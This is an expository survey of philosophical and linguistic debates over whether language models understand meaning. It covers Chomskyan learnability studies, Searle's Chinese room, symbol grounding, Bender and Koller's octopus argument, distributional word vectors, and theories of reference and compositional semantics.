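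As the participants got better at the real rules, activity increased in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that is important for grammar. There was no such increase as they got better at the invented rules. Chomskyans conclude that people solve a counting rule as a puzzle, using general intelligence rather than the language faculty. Their claim is therefore about how people normally acquire a language, and a test score can't confirm or refute it.

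This helps the Chomskyan case in one respect. Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 used the same kind of internal solution for natural and counting rules, with no sign of separate systems for language and puzzles. The two methods are too different to compare directly, since a brain scan shows which regions are active, while an intervention on a network shows which activity affects its output. But if humans have a boundary between possible and impossible languages, nobody has yet found its counterpart in a network.

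### The route and the result

McCoy and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the poverty of the stimulus, in which children need a constraint that excludes linear rules, from a milder one, in which they need only a bias towards hierarchy. The network experiments count against the strong version but are compatible with the milder one, because every network has biases. The experiments also can't show that people lack the constraint, since, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, people might have it even if a learner could manage without it.

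Futrell and Mahowald also do not deny that children have innate biases, and they allow that some may be specific to language. They object to the assumption that these biases must be strict and purely linguistic. Their main example of a different kind of bias is information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to occur close together. A person or network that processes words in order may find languages with this property easier. Kallini and Potts suggest weakening the nearly perfect memory that many language models have for earlier words, which might bring the models' preferences closer to ours. Researchers could then use impossible languages to find out which features of a learner produce which preferences, instead of using them as a pass-or-fail test.

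For now, language models are poor accounts of how children learn. They need far more language than children do to perform as well, and it seems to make little difference whether their training text resembles what children hear. Small models also learn the uses of "the" in a different order from children. But none of this shows that a fully trained model fails to understand English. An adult may learn English from a textbook, by memorising rules and translating sentences. No child learns a first language that way, yet this isn't evidence that the adult doesn't understand English.

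A Chomskyan would reply that the adult already had a human language faculty and a first language to build on. In *Aspects*, Chomsky says a theory of language must both correctly describe what speakers know and explain how children come to know it from the speech they hear. In his view, the same properties that let people acquire English make some conceivable languages unlearnable for them. A system without those properties may produce English sentences, but it has learned a different kind of thing that happens to match English where people have checked.

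Part of this reply rests on a definition. If knowing English means having a human language faculty in a certain state, then no machine knows English and no experiment is relevant. The rest is a prediction that researchers can test. Learners with different biases should generalise differently wherever their experience fits more than one rule, so a model that handles common sentences as people do should handle some rare ones differently. The small models' trouble with questions and the linear rule that persisted inside Ahuja and colleagues' networks both fit this prediction. The prediction is a good reason to test large models on unusual sentences, but the results of those tests would then be the evidence, regardless of how the models had learned.

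One difference in experience could matter more directly. Parents point at things and talk about what they and their child are both looking at, so a child who hears "cup" often has one in front of her. Adding pictures to the training data has not yet helped small models much, and no entry in BabyLM's image category beat the organisers' own models in 2024. But these results can't show whether experience with cups is only one way to learn what "cup" means or is part of understanding the word.

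## Why might text alone be unable to teach meaning?

Some philosophers and linguists argue that nobody could learn what "cup" means from text alone, however much they read. The philosopher Peter Winch made a similar point in 1958, when he wrote that understanding Chinese is not a matter of having "a firm grasp of the statistical probabilities" of Chinese words.

John Searle's Chinese room, the best-known argument of this kind, goes further. If it is sound, no computer program is enough for understanding, whatever data went into it.

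### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger that arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people conclude that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions whether he did. Schank's programs could draw such conclusions too, because they contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

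Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" said that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, tested this by putting himself in the computer's place. He imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has a rule book in English that identifies the characters purely by their shapes and tells him which ones to pass out of the room in response to others. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions and the characters he passes out answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument then runs as follows:

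1. If strong AI is right, running the right program is enough to understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program, because he carries out the same steps on the same symbols as the computer would.
3. Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the program is not enough, and the computer doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle argued that a program has syntax but no semantics. Its rules respond to the shapes of symbols, and shapes don't determine what symbols are about. He called the brain a machine and allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might have minds too. But he held that a mind depends on what its physical parts can cause, and that a program can't supply those causal powers because it could run on almost anything.

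Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so no conversation with a computer could refute his argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that Turing's test is therefore inadequate if Searle is right. Searle says that in the room he lacks intentionality, the property by which a thought or a word is about something. In that respect the argument concerns reference. But it also relies on experience, because readers accept the third step by imagining what they would be aware of in the room. In later versions, Searle made consciousness the real target.

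A language model gets its rules from training instead of a programmer, but this makes no difference to Searle's argument, since a person could still work through the arithmetic by hand. Each of Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights requires roughly a multiplication and an addition for every word. At one operation per second, the person would need nearly 26,000 years to produce a single word. A calculation of that size is harder to picture than a man with a rule book, which is a reason to distrust our intuitions about it, though it doesn't show that the process would amount to understanding.

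### The whole room and the robot

Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, later wrote that the overwhelming majority of commentators still thought the argument was "dead wrong". Many of them gave the systems reply. They agreed that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but said he is only one part of a system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system does understand it.

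Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either.

This last step is doubtful. Suppose the man memorises rules for working out somebody's income tax, with all the numbers and instructions in a code he can't read. He would calculate the tax without knowing it, so a process inside a person can do something the person is unaware of. Searle would reply that this is a tax calculation only for people who know the code. He says much the same about the Chinese answers, which carry information only "in the eyes of the programmers and the interpreters".

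Searle also asks why anyone would think the system understands, apart from the fact that it gives the right answers. If right answers are enough, he says, we might as well say the stomach understands, since at some level of description it processes information too. The comparison is weak, because a stomach can't answer questions about a story. But he is right that the systems reply only identifies where understanding might be. Its supporters need some further reason to think the system understands, such as evidence about how it works inside.

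The robot reply is that connecting the computer to the world would supply what is missing. The computer would be placed inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, which could walk around, hammer nails and eat. Searle points out that this already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes what the sensors supply as "just more Chinese".

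If this answer works, it applies to models that control robots and to language models trained on images, since a photograph reaches the network as a list of numbers. Searle extends it even to a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man who turns valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

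But Searle's answer to the robot reply shows only that the man inside doesn't know where the symbols come from. A cell in a person's visual cortex doesn't know that its signals come from the eyes, yet the person can see. If words refer to things because of causal links between them, the robot's word for "hamburger" might refer to hamburgers even though the man doesn't know it does. The robot reply therefore answers Searle fairly well on reference but poorly on experience, since a camera gives no obvious reason to think that the robot is aware of anything.

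Searle also argued that people confuse simulation with the real thing. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to make anyone wet, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. But for some things, a good enough simulation is the real thing. When an AI model produced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in 2026, the counterexample was real. The comparison with rain supports Searle's argument only if understanding is more like getting wet than like calculating, which is what he set out to prove.

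### Where Searle and Chomsky part

Searle and Chomsky agree that a program's fluent answers don't explain how people use language. Both accept computers as tools for studying the mind, but object to treating a successful program as a theory of the mind.

Chomsky and Searle disagree about whether there is a fact to discover about a computer's understanding. Chomsky thinks that saying a room or a computer thinks is a choice about words. Critics had already told Searle that understanding comes in degrees and that whether to call something "understanding" is often a matter for decision. He agreed, but said this was beside the point because there are clear cases. He understands English well, German badly and Chinese not at all, while his car and his adding machine understand nothing. In his view, it is also a fact that a computer understands nothing of a story.

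Searle is right that a vague word like "understand" can still have clear cases. An adding machine clearly doesn't understand anything, but this is less clear for a system that can discuss a story and correct a reader's mistakes about it. Searle needs the Chinese room argument to show that such a system doesn't understand either, so the argument can't assume this.

Chomsky's followers also can't use the Chinese room to argue against statistics in particular. Suppose a programmer wrote a flawless generative grammar of Chinese, with hierarchical phrases and no probabilities. A person in the room could follow those rules by shape too, and would still understand nothing. Anyone who uses Searle's argument against language models must therefore accept that a computer with the right grammar wouldn't understand Chinese either. Chomsky could easily accept this, since he never said that a grammar amounts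 to a speaker. But Bolhuis and colleagues can't rely on Searle's argument to support their complaint about strings and probabilities.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990, Harnad drew a narrower problem from Searle's example and named it the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would look up one word and find others they couldn't read, then look those up and find more. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) calls this a "merry-go-round" of symbols. Harnad asked how the meaning of symbols could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

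Unlike Searle, Harnad thought a machine could solve the symbol grounding problem. It would need non-symbolic representations, some preserving how things look or sound and others picking out the features that members of a category share. He expected neural networks to learn these from sensory input and pass the results to a symbolic system. A machine that could recognise horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from the words "striped horse", without having seen a zebra.

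Grounding some words could therefore be enough to learn others. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, asks how many words a person must already know before definitions can supply the rest. A dictionary with four entries shows the idea:

> mare: a female horse
>
> foal: a young horse
>
> big: not small
>
> small: not big

Someone who knows "not" and can recognise horses, females, young animals and small things can work out "mare", "foal" and "big" from the dictionary entries. Someone who knows none of these can still notice that "mare" and "foal" are related and that "big" and "small" are opposites. But the entries would look the same if "big" and "small" swapped meanings. A much larger dictionary, or a library of ordinary prose, would rule out many such swaps. Harnad argues that even then, nothing in the text would connect the word "horse" to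 actual horses.

Harnad's argument is about reference and doesn't depend on what the machine experiences. *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes that he aimed it only at symbolic AI, while Searle also aimed his at neural networks. Still, a base model is in much the same position as the reader of the dictionary because, unlike the networks in Harnad's solution, it doesn't learn from the senses. A model that learns to find horses in photographs partly meets Harnad's requirement, and a robot that could find a horse and feed it would come closer, though in Searle's view neither ability would give a machine understanding.

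### Bender and Koller's argument

Searle assumed that a machine could converse perfectly and denied that it would understand. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a machine which learns only from text won't converse perfectly in the first place. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey:

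$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of intents, and $M$ contains the pairs of expressions and intents that go together. For example, "Open the window!" might be paired with the speaker's wish that the hearer open a particular window. Understanding an expression $e$ means recovering the intent $i$ behind it. Expressions also have a conventional meaning that stays the same across situations, but a hearer often needs more than that to recover the intent. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the hearer has to work out that this means putting a hand inside a coat.

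The core of the argument is short:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data about one side of it alone.
4. Therefore, a model trained only on form can't learn meaning.

The third step is the controversial one. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, observes that statistical models routinely learn things that are absent from their data. For instance, Pereira's model found word classes in newspaper text that didn't label them. Bender and Koller could answer that the model found groups of words, and that someone who already knew English had to recognise one group as nouns. Similarly, a text-only learner might discover a pattern that matches the structure of people's intents without connecting it to a real window. The argument is therefore much stronger if meaning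 requires that connection than if it requires only the right structure.

Bender and Koller also cite research on children, who don't learn language from its sounds alone. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word when the speaker was looking at the same object as they were, but not when the speaker was behind a screen. These findings are good evidence that shared attention matters when young children learn language, but not that every learner needs it.

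### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at statistics, and in time he can predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

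At first A notices nothing, because most of the messages are small talk and O can produce more of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how to improve it. O doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so he replies with something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes that a person wrote the words and meant something by them.

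Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to turn them into a weapon. O has nothing useful to say, and Bender and Koller write that he would now fail Turing's test if A survived long enough to notice.

Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the same emergency, a bear attack. The first of its five responses included "Take one stick and punch the bear". When they prompted it with "Three plus five equals", it continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once without a number. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

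That prediction failed within the year. GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI had also trained only to predict text, could do three-digit arithmetic after a few examples. According to Michael, the blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 several of Bender and Koller's prompts, and it got the sums right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Michael thought the advice was weak evidence, since the model may have been repeating guidance from the National Park Service. But GPT-2's failures were also weak evidence, because it had learned to continue web pages, and a web page with an unfinished sum doesn't always go on to give the right answer.

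Today's chatbots can discuss a catapult design in detail and suggest changes to it. This ability isn't a direct test of a claim about learning from text alone, because predicting text was only the first stage of their training. But it counts against one of Bender and Koller's supporting arguments, that O could keep up with people's constantly new intentions only by memorising infinitely many replies. The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can handle problems whose answers nobody had written down, so memorising replies isn't the only alternative to understanding.

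It is harder to say what would refute the main claim. Koller agreed in the 2020 discussion that unrestricted conversation would "eventually expose" a learner that had only form. As Michael points out, this means only that there is some test the learner would fail, and no number of passed tests can rule that out. Bender said in the same discussion that the point was what was missing from O's input, not really whether O could fool A. On this reading, better answers are not evidence against the claim.

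Bender and Koller move between these two readings when they discuss translation. Researchers had recently built systems that learned to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller acknowledge that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that such a result might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That position is consistent, but it means translation can't be used to test whether a system has learned meaning.

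### Stochastic parrots

In a 2021 paper mainly about the risks of large language models, Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors gave the view its best-known slogan. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means randomly determined) that stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

A "stochastic parrot" doesn't have to repeat existing text, although the name suggests repetition, as does Turing's phrase about learning "parrot fashion". It may produce sentences that nobody has ever written, even a new proof, because the definition concerns only whether there is any meaning behind the words. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the slogan on Twitter in December 2022: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". This fails as an argument because people do usually have something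 they want to convey.

Potts, Icard and colleagues were more cautious in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They found it far from obvious that such models could ever understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't. Bender hasn't softened her view, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines".

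Her 2020 argument with Koller doesn't by itself support that description of current chatbots. They wrote that it doesn't apply to a system whose further training data mark how pieces of text relate in meaning, as reading-comprehension exercises do. They also accepted that a system could learn meaning from text combined with photographs or records of successful communication, to the extent that these data reflect what people intended. A learner can infer something about what a caption refers to from the photograph beside it, and something about what a person wanted from their preference between two answers. Extending the argument to systems trained this way would require showing that the data carry too little information about intentions or that the systems fail to use it. The separate objection that a model has no intentions of its own when it produces a sentence would still apply, but it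 concerns whether the model means anything by its words, not whether it can learn what other people mean by theirs.

### A toehold

A system that has learned only from text might need just a little contact with the world to connect many of its words to things. Michael imagines that O has learned from the cable where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and washed out to saturated, without knowing what any of these scales are. O then climbs onto the island, and A shows him what "light", "warm" and "saturated" look like. O can now pick out something lavender, though nobody has shown him the colour. Michael concludes that O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

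Bender accepted part of this in the discussion, saying that a learner with a "toe hold" could in principle combine it with the structure of language "to get a long ways". The question then, as with the dictionary, is how much a learner must get from outside the text before it can learn the rest from the text.

Computer code is one place where text alone might provide evidence of meaning. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without seeing what the programs do when they run. They hold that it couldn't learn to execute a program. But programmers write tests, which specify what a piece of code should produce. A test might require `square(4)` to equal 16. To predict the "16", a model has to infer what the function does, or at least guess it from similar code. Bender and Koller reply that developers would have to equip a learner to identify and interpret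 such tests, which would be a form of partial grounding. Michael doubts this, because tests are easy to recognise by their form and attending to them would help a model predict well.

### What assertions can and can't reveal

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this disagreement into a mathematical problem. Their learner has no access to the world, but it may ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If $[e \mid \kappa]$ is the value of expression $e$ in context $\kappa$, the answer to each question is

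$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [e \mid \kappa] = [e' \mid \kappa] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

These answers stand for everything the learner might gather from tests in code or from sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". The learner must give each expression an internal representation, and it succeeds if someone with only the representations and the context can always tell whether two expressions have the same value.

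Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can group expressions by value just by querying whether pairs of them are equal, if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid. They call this property strong transparency, and arithmetic has it. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals "2+6", and stops at the first that does, which is "8". It would also stop at "8" for "5+3", so both expressions get the same representation. The learner has grouped the expressions correctly, but it hasn't learned what they refer to.

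The second proof concerns programs in which the value of an expression depends on context:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program has an actual number in place of `n`, while `M` is a fixed value that the learner isn't given and that may be infinite. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True`, which always have the same value if `M` is infinite. Suppose the learner compares them in programs where `n` is 5, 80 and 1,000, and they match each time. `M` could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, in which case the two expressions differ once `n` reaches 1,001. Testing larger numbers doesn't help, because `M` could still be finite and larger than all of them. Whenever the learner stops testing, it will have the same representations whether `M` is infinite or just larger than every number tested, and they will be wrong in one of those cases.

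This proof doesn't show that a language model can't learn what programs do, because it requires the learner to be right for every possible `n`, with no errors. Merrill and colleagues point out that if `n` has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range of values. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions. No person is right about every program of unlimited size either, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that a definition that tolerates errors might better capture understanding.

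In other ways, their learner's task is easier than a language model's. It can ask anything and always gets a true answer, whereas real text contains mistakes, lies and fiction. People also tend to write about what is unusual, so black sheep may be overrepresented in a model's training text. English is also far from strongly transparent. "She" and "today" refer to different things in different conversations, and "that" may refer to something the speaker is pointing at, which the surrounding words needn't identify. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect them to be harder to learn than code.

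Their proofs are about whether a learner can reproduce relations of meaning, which is closer to behaviour than to reference or experience. They don't cover learners that also see pictures or act, although Merrill and colleagues suggest treating each extra source as another kind of question the learner may ask. In their example, acting wouldn't help much. A learner that could run the programs would see `True` or `False`, which it can already learn by asking whether `leq()` equals `True`. Unless it could look up `M` directly, it still couldn't rule out a very large value of `M`. The impossibility here comes from having to generalise from a finite number of cases, and people who can see and touch things have to do that too.

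## How could patterns of word use be enough for meaning?

A language model's training text records which words people have used together. The case for learning meaning from such a record goes back to Harris and Firth, who thought that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Researchers can apply this idea by counting how often words occur together.

### Vectors from counts

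Suppose a small collection of text contains four nouns, and a researcher counts how often each one occurs near "the", "drink" and "drive".

| | the | drink | drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 20 | 18 | 2 | 40 |
| coffee | 40 | 38 | 2 | 80 |
| car | 40 | 2 | 38 | 80 |
| truck | 20 | 2 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 60 | 60 | 240 |

The three counts for each noun form a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in space, so the researcher can measure how far apart two words are. The raw counts give a silly result. "Tea" is about 28 units from "coffee" but only 23 from "truck", mainly because "tea" and "truck" are equally rare in this text. Pointwise mutual information corrects for how common the words are:

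$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

$p(w,c)$ is the share of the 240 cases in which word $w$ occurs near context word $c$, and $p(w)\,p(c)$ is the share expected if the two words occurred independently. "Tea" occurs near "drink" in 18 of the 240 cases, or 0.075. The expected share is 1/6 × 1/4, or about 0.042. The ratio of the actual share to the expected share is 1.8, and its natural logarithm is 0.59. All four nouns score zero with "the", because the word is equally common near each of them.

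| | the | drink | drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| coffee | 0 | 0.64 | −2.30 |
| car | 0 | −2.30 | 0.64 |
| truck | 0 | −1.61 | 0.59 |

"Tea" is now 0.7 units from "coffee" and 3.1 from "truck", although the calculation used no information about drinks or vehicles.

Language models learn their vectors by predicting words instead of counting pairs, but words from similar contexts still end up close together. This helps explain how systems can learn to translate without any translated examples. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that researchers can line up the word vectors from texts in two languages. The method works only if the words are arranged similarly in both languages, which they presumably are because the speakers write about much the same world.

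### What the counts miss

Adding up the word vectors in a sentence gives the same total for "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" have similar vectors because people use both words to describe things like tea and weather. Negation is also hard to capture, because "not" occurs in sentences on every subject and the words around it give little idea of how it changes a sentence.

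The vectors also have no obvious link to the things that words refer to. If someone replaced every word in the text with a code number, the distances between vectors would stay the same, and they would not show which number stood for tea.

A single vector per word must also cover all the word's senses, such as the bank of a river and the bank that lends money. Transformers avoid this problem, as Millière and Buckner explain, by giving each word a generic vector and revising it layer by layer according to the context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can come to include information about "class". The network also uses information about word position, so it can represent a dog that bites differently from a dog that is bitten, and "hot" differently after "not". The design makes this possible, but researchers have to test whether a particular network does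 it reliably.

Context doesn't obviously help with reference, because each layer only turns vectors into other vectors. Still, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Anyone who agrees has to explain either why understanding doesn't require reference or how such a model could have it.

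### A word's role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill think that reference is only one part of meaning, and that some terms have meaning without it. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. People can also work out that a king of San Francisco would probably live in the Presidio, a former army base there, even though the city has no king.

They make the same point about "postage stamp", which looks like an easy case for reference. People can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that grow wings and fly the letter to its destination. Nobody has considered all of these in advance, so a stock of known examples can't fix the concept. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that a stamp is, roughly, something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, a word's meaning is mainly its conceptual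 role, or how its concept connects to others such as payment and delivery. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that the cards could be used to buy stamps.

They argue that a model could learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. They also cite a 1980 result by Packard and colleagues, who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct a system with many dimensions from a record of just one.

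A pendulum's state, for example, consists of its angle and speed, but someone who records only the angle over time can recover both. If the pendulum is at 10 degrees and was at 8 degrees a tenth of a second ago, it is moving at about 20 degrees per second. Text might likewise be a partial record from which a learner could recover some of the thinking behind it. Nobody has proved this. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that it is plausible and that intuition is a poor guide to what text can reveal.

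They find a similar case in biology. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, often places parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data didn't include the ions. It can presumably do this because the ions had affected the protein shapes in the data.

A thought experiment by Hilary Putnam shows the main difficulty with this theory. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, speakers on both draw the same inferences from "water", so the word has the same role. But it refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, so role alone doesn't determine what a word refers to.

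Piantadosi and Hill can reply that reference is an optional part of a word's role, and that it matters for "water" but not for "justice". They say that discovering water's composition enriched the concept and even changed what the word referred to. Mandelkern and Linzen think the meaning obviously didn't change, because scientists had discovered something about the stuff people already called water. Mandelkern and Linzen's description fits the history better. People who once thought whales were fish were wrong about whales, which would be hard to explain if the reference of "whale" had changed when people learned more.

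Millière and Buckner point out that Ned Block, who developed a version of this theory, required a concept's role to connect perception with action. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even inferentialism, which explains meaning by inference, needs some link of this kind, such as the one between seeing a cat and saying "this is a cat". A model trained only on text has at most the connections between concepts, without those to perception and action. That may be enough for "and", whose meaning consists entirely in what follows from sentences that contain it, and perhaps for "prime number", but it is less convincing for "cat".

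### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen keep the requirement that words refer, but argue that speakers can meet it very easily. In their example, Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved this, he says something false about Peano. His only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, but "Peano" still refers to Peano because Luke learned the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern wouldn't refer to anybody.

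Experts can also help determine what a word refers to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false because the speaker's word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

Suppose a language model learns from the sentence Luke read and then repeats the mistake. Mandelkern and Linzen see no reason to deny that the model's word refers to Peano just because the model has never encountered him, since Luke hasn't either. The model's training text consists of strings that people have used to refer to things, and the history of those strings can fix their reference even if the learner has no access to it. They note that this doesn't directly answer Bender and Koller, who deny that a model can learn the relation between words and what they mean. A word can stand in that relation even if the system that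 produced it has learned nothing about the relation.

The main objection concerns intentions. The philosopher Saul Kripke held that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker they learned it from. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that Putnam had a similar requirement, and warns against making it trivial to belong to a linguistic community. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that any expression allows many interpretations, so determining meaning in general requires speakers' intentions, which language models lack.

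Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't involve an explicit thought about one's community, since small children use words to refer. They leave open whether a model could have an implicit version of it. Millière and Buckner describe several attempts to explain reference without the intention. Koch argues that a model's design replaces it, because the design ensures that the model continues past patterns of use. Pepp thinks that even mechanical repetition can pass on a word's reference. Lederman and Mahowald point out that repetition can't explain reference when a model draws a picture out of typed characters and invents names for the picture's parts, because those names have no earlier use.

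If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, a photocopy of Luke's message also refers to Peano. That seems right, but nobody would say the photocopier understands the message. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly warns that appealing to the history of words can make reference look "too thin". Reference is weaker evidence of understanding if it is this easy to achieve. Mandelkern and Linzen have a good answer to the charge that a model's words can't be about anything, but it doesn't settle whether the model understands what they are about.

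Their closing example has the same limit. In it, Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that his words refer to things, so isolation doesn't rule out reference. But Izzy also has a human brain and apparently wants to leave, so readers can easily credit him with the intentions that critics say a model lacks.

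### States that training selects

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, whose final version Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière published in February 2026, asks whether a model's internal states, rather than its words, could represent things in the world regardless of how anyone interprets them. A state must be able to misrepresent something in order to represent it, so carrying information isn't enough. Smoke carries information about fire, for example, but smoke without fire doesn't misrepresent anything.

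Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with a frog. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in the frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and would never be wrong. Many philosophers answer that the state exists because detecting flies helped frogs to eat, so its function is to detect flies. On this view, when a bee triggers the state, the state misrepresents the bee as a fly.

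*The Vector Grounding Problem* therefore sets two conditions for a state to have meaning. The state must carry information about something, possibly through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because it carries that information. Text helps meet the first condition because the world affects what people write. For example, people tend to narrate events in the order they happened. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of testimony.

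Selection comes mainly from later training. Suppose a model sometimes names Canberra as the capital of Australia and sometimes Sydney. If people reward the correct answer, training strengthens the internal states that led to it, and those states persist because the information they carried was accurate. Next-word prediction less obviously selects states for accuracy, because it rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that next-word prediction may be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board games. Their argument is therefore strongest for chatbots, which receive the later training, while Bender and Koller's is strongest for base models.

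The frog's problem also arises here, and it is harder to solve. People reward answers they believe, so if they share a misconception, training will favour the false answer. A state selected by this process might have the function of tracking what is true, or only what people find convincing. The two usually coincide, so it is hard to tell which one the state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's representations may be partly "alien" and needn't match human concepts. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that evidence that a state represents something isn't enough to show that it represents what we mean by the word.

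Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the connection between representations and things is the right one to look for, but considers the problem unsolved. In a comment on the paper's blog summary, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a selected state differs from the settings of an industrial controller, which engineers also tune until the machine behaves well. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller represents something simple, such as a temperature. They say explicitly that such representations don't amount to understanding language or having a mind.

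### How meanings combine

Word vectors and histories of reference don't explain how the meanings of words combine into the meaning of a sentence. Formal semantics, which grew out of the work of the logician Richard Montague, translates sentences into logical formulas. In a standard treatment, "every" and "no" each relate two sets:

$$\text{every}(A)(B) \text{ is true if } A \subseteq B, \qquad \text{no}(A)(B) \text{ is true if } A \cap B = \varnothing$$

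"Every wug sings" is true when every member of $A$, the set of wugs, is also in $B$, the set of things that sing. Anyone who accepts that sentence, and accepts that Pim is a wug, must accept that Pim sings, whatever a wug is.

Formal semantics can therefore explain inferences that counts of neighbouring words can't. But *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics* (2013) points out that formal semantics, unlike those counts, doesn't represent how close two expressions are in meaning. Its formulas would not place "tea" nearer to "coffee" than to "truck".

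Goodale and Mascarenhas defend this division of labour in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article. They say that formal semantics "has never had much to say about the meanings of content words", which leaves it free to study how meanings combine. They also deny that idioms make language less compositional, since "kick the bucket" has a regular literal meaning as well as its idiomatic one. Composition also doesn't have to mean adding properties together. A fake lawyer isn't a lawyer, and a big flea isn't a big creature, but semanticists have had ways of handling such phrases since Montague.

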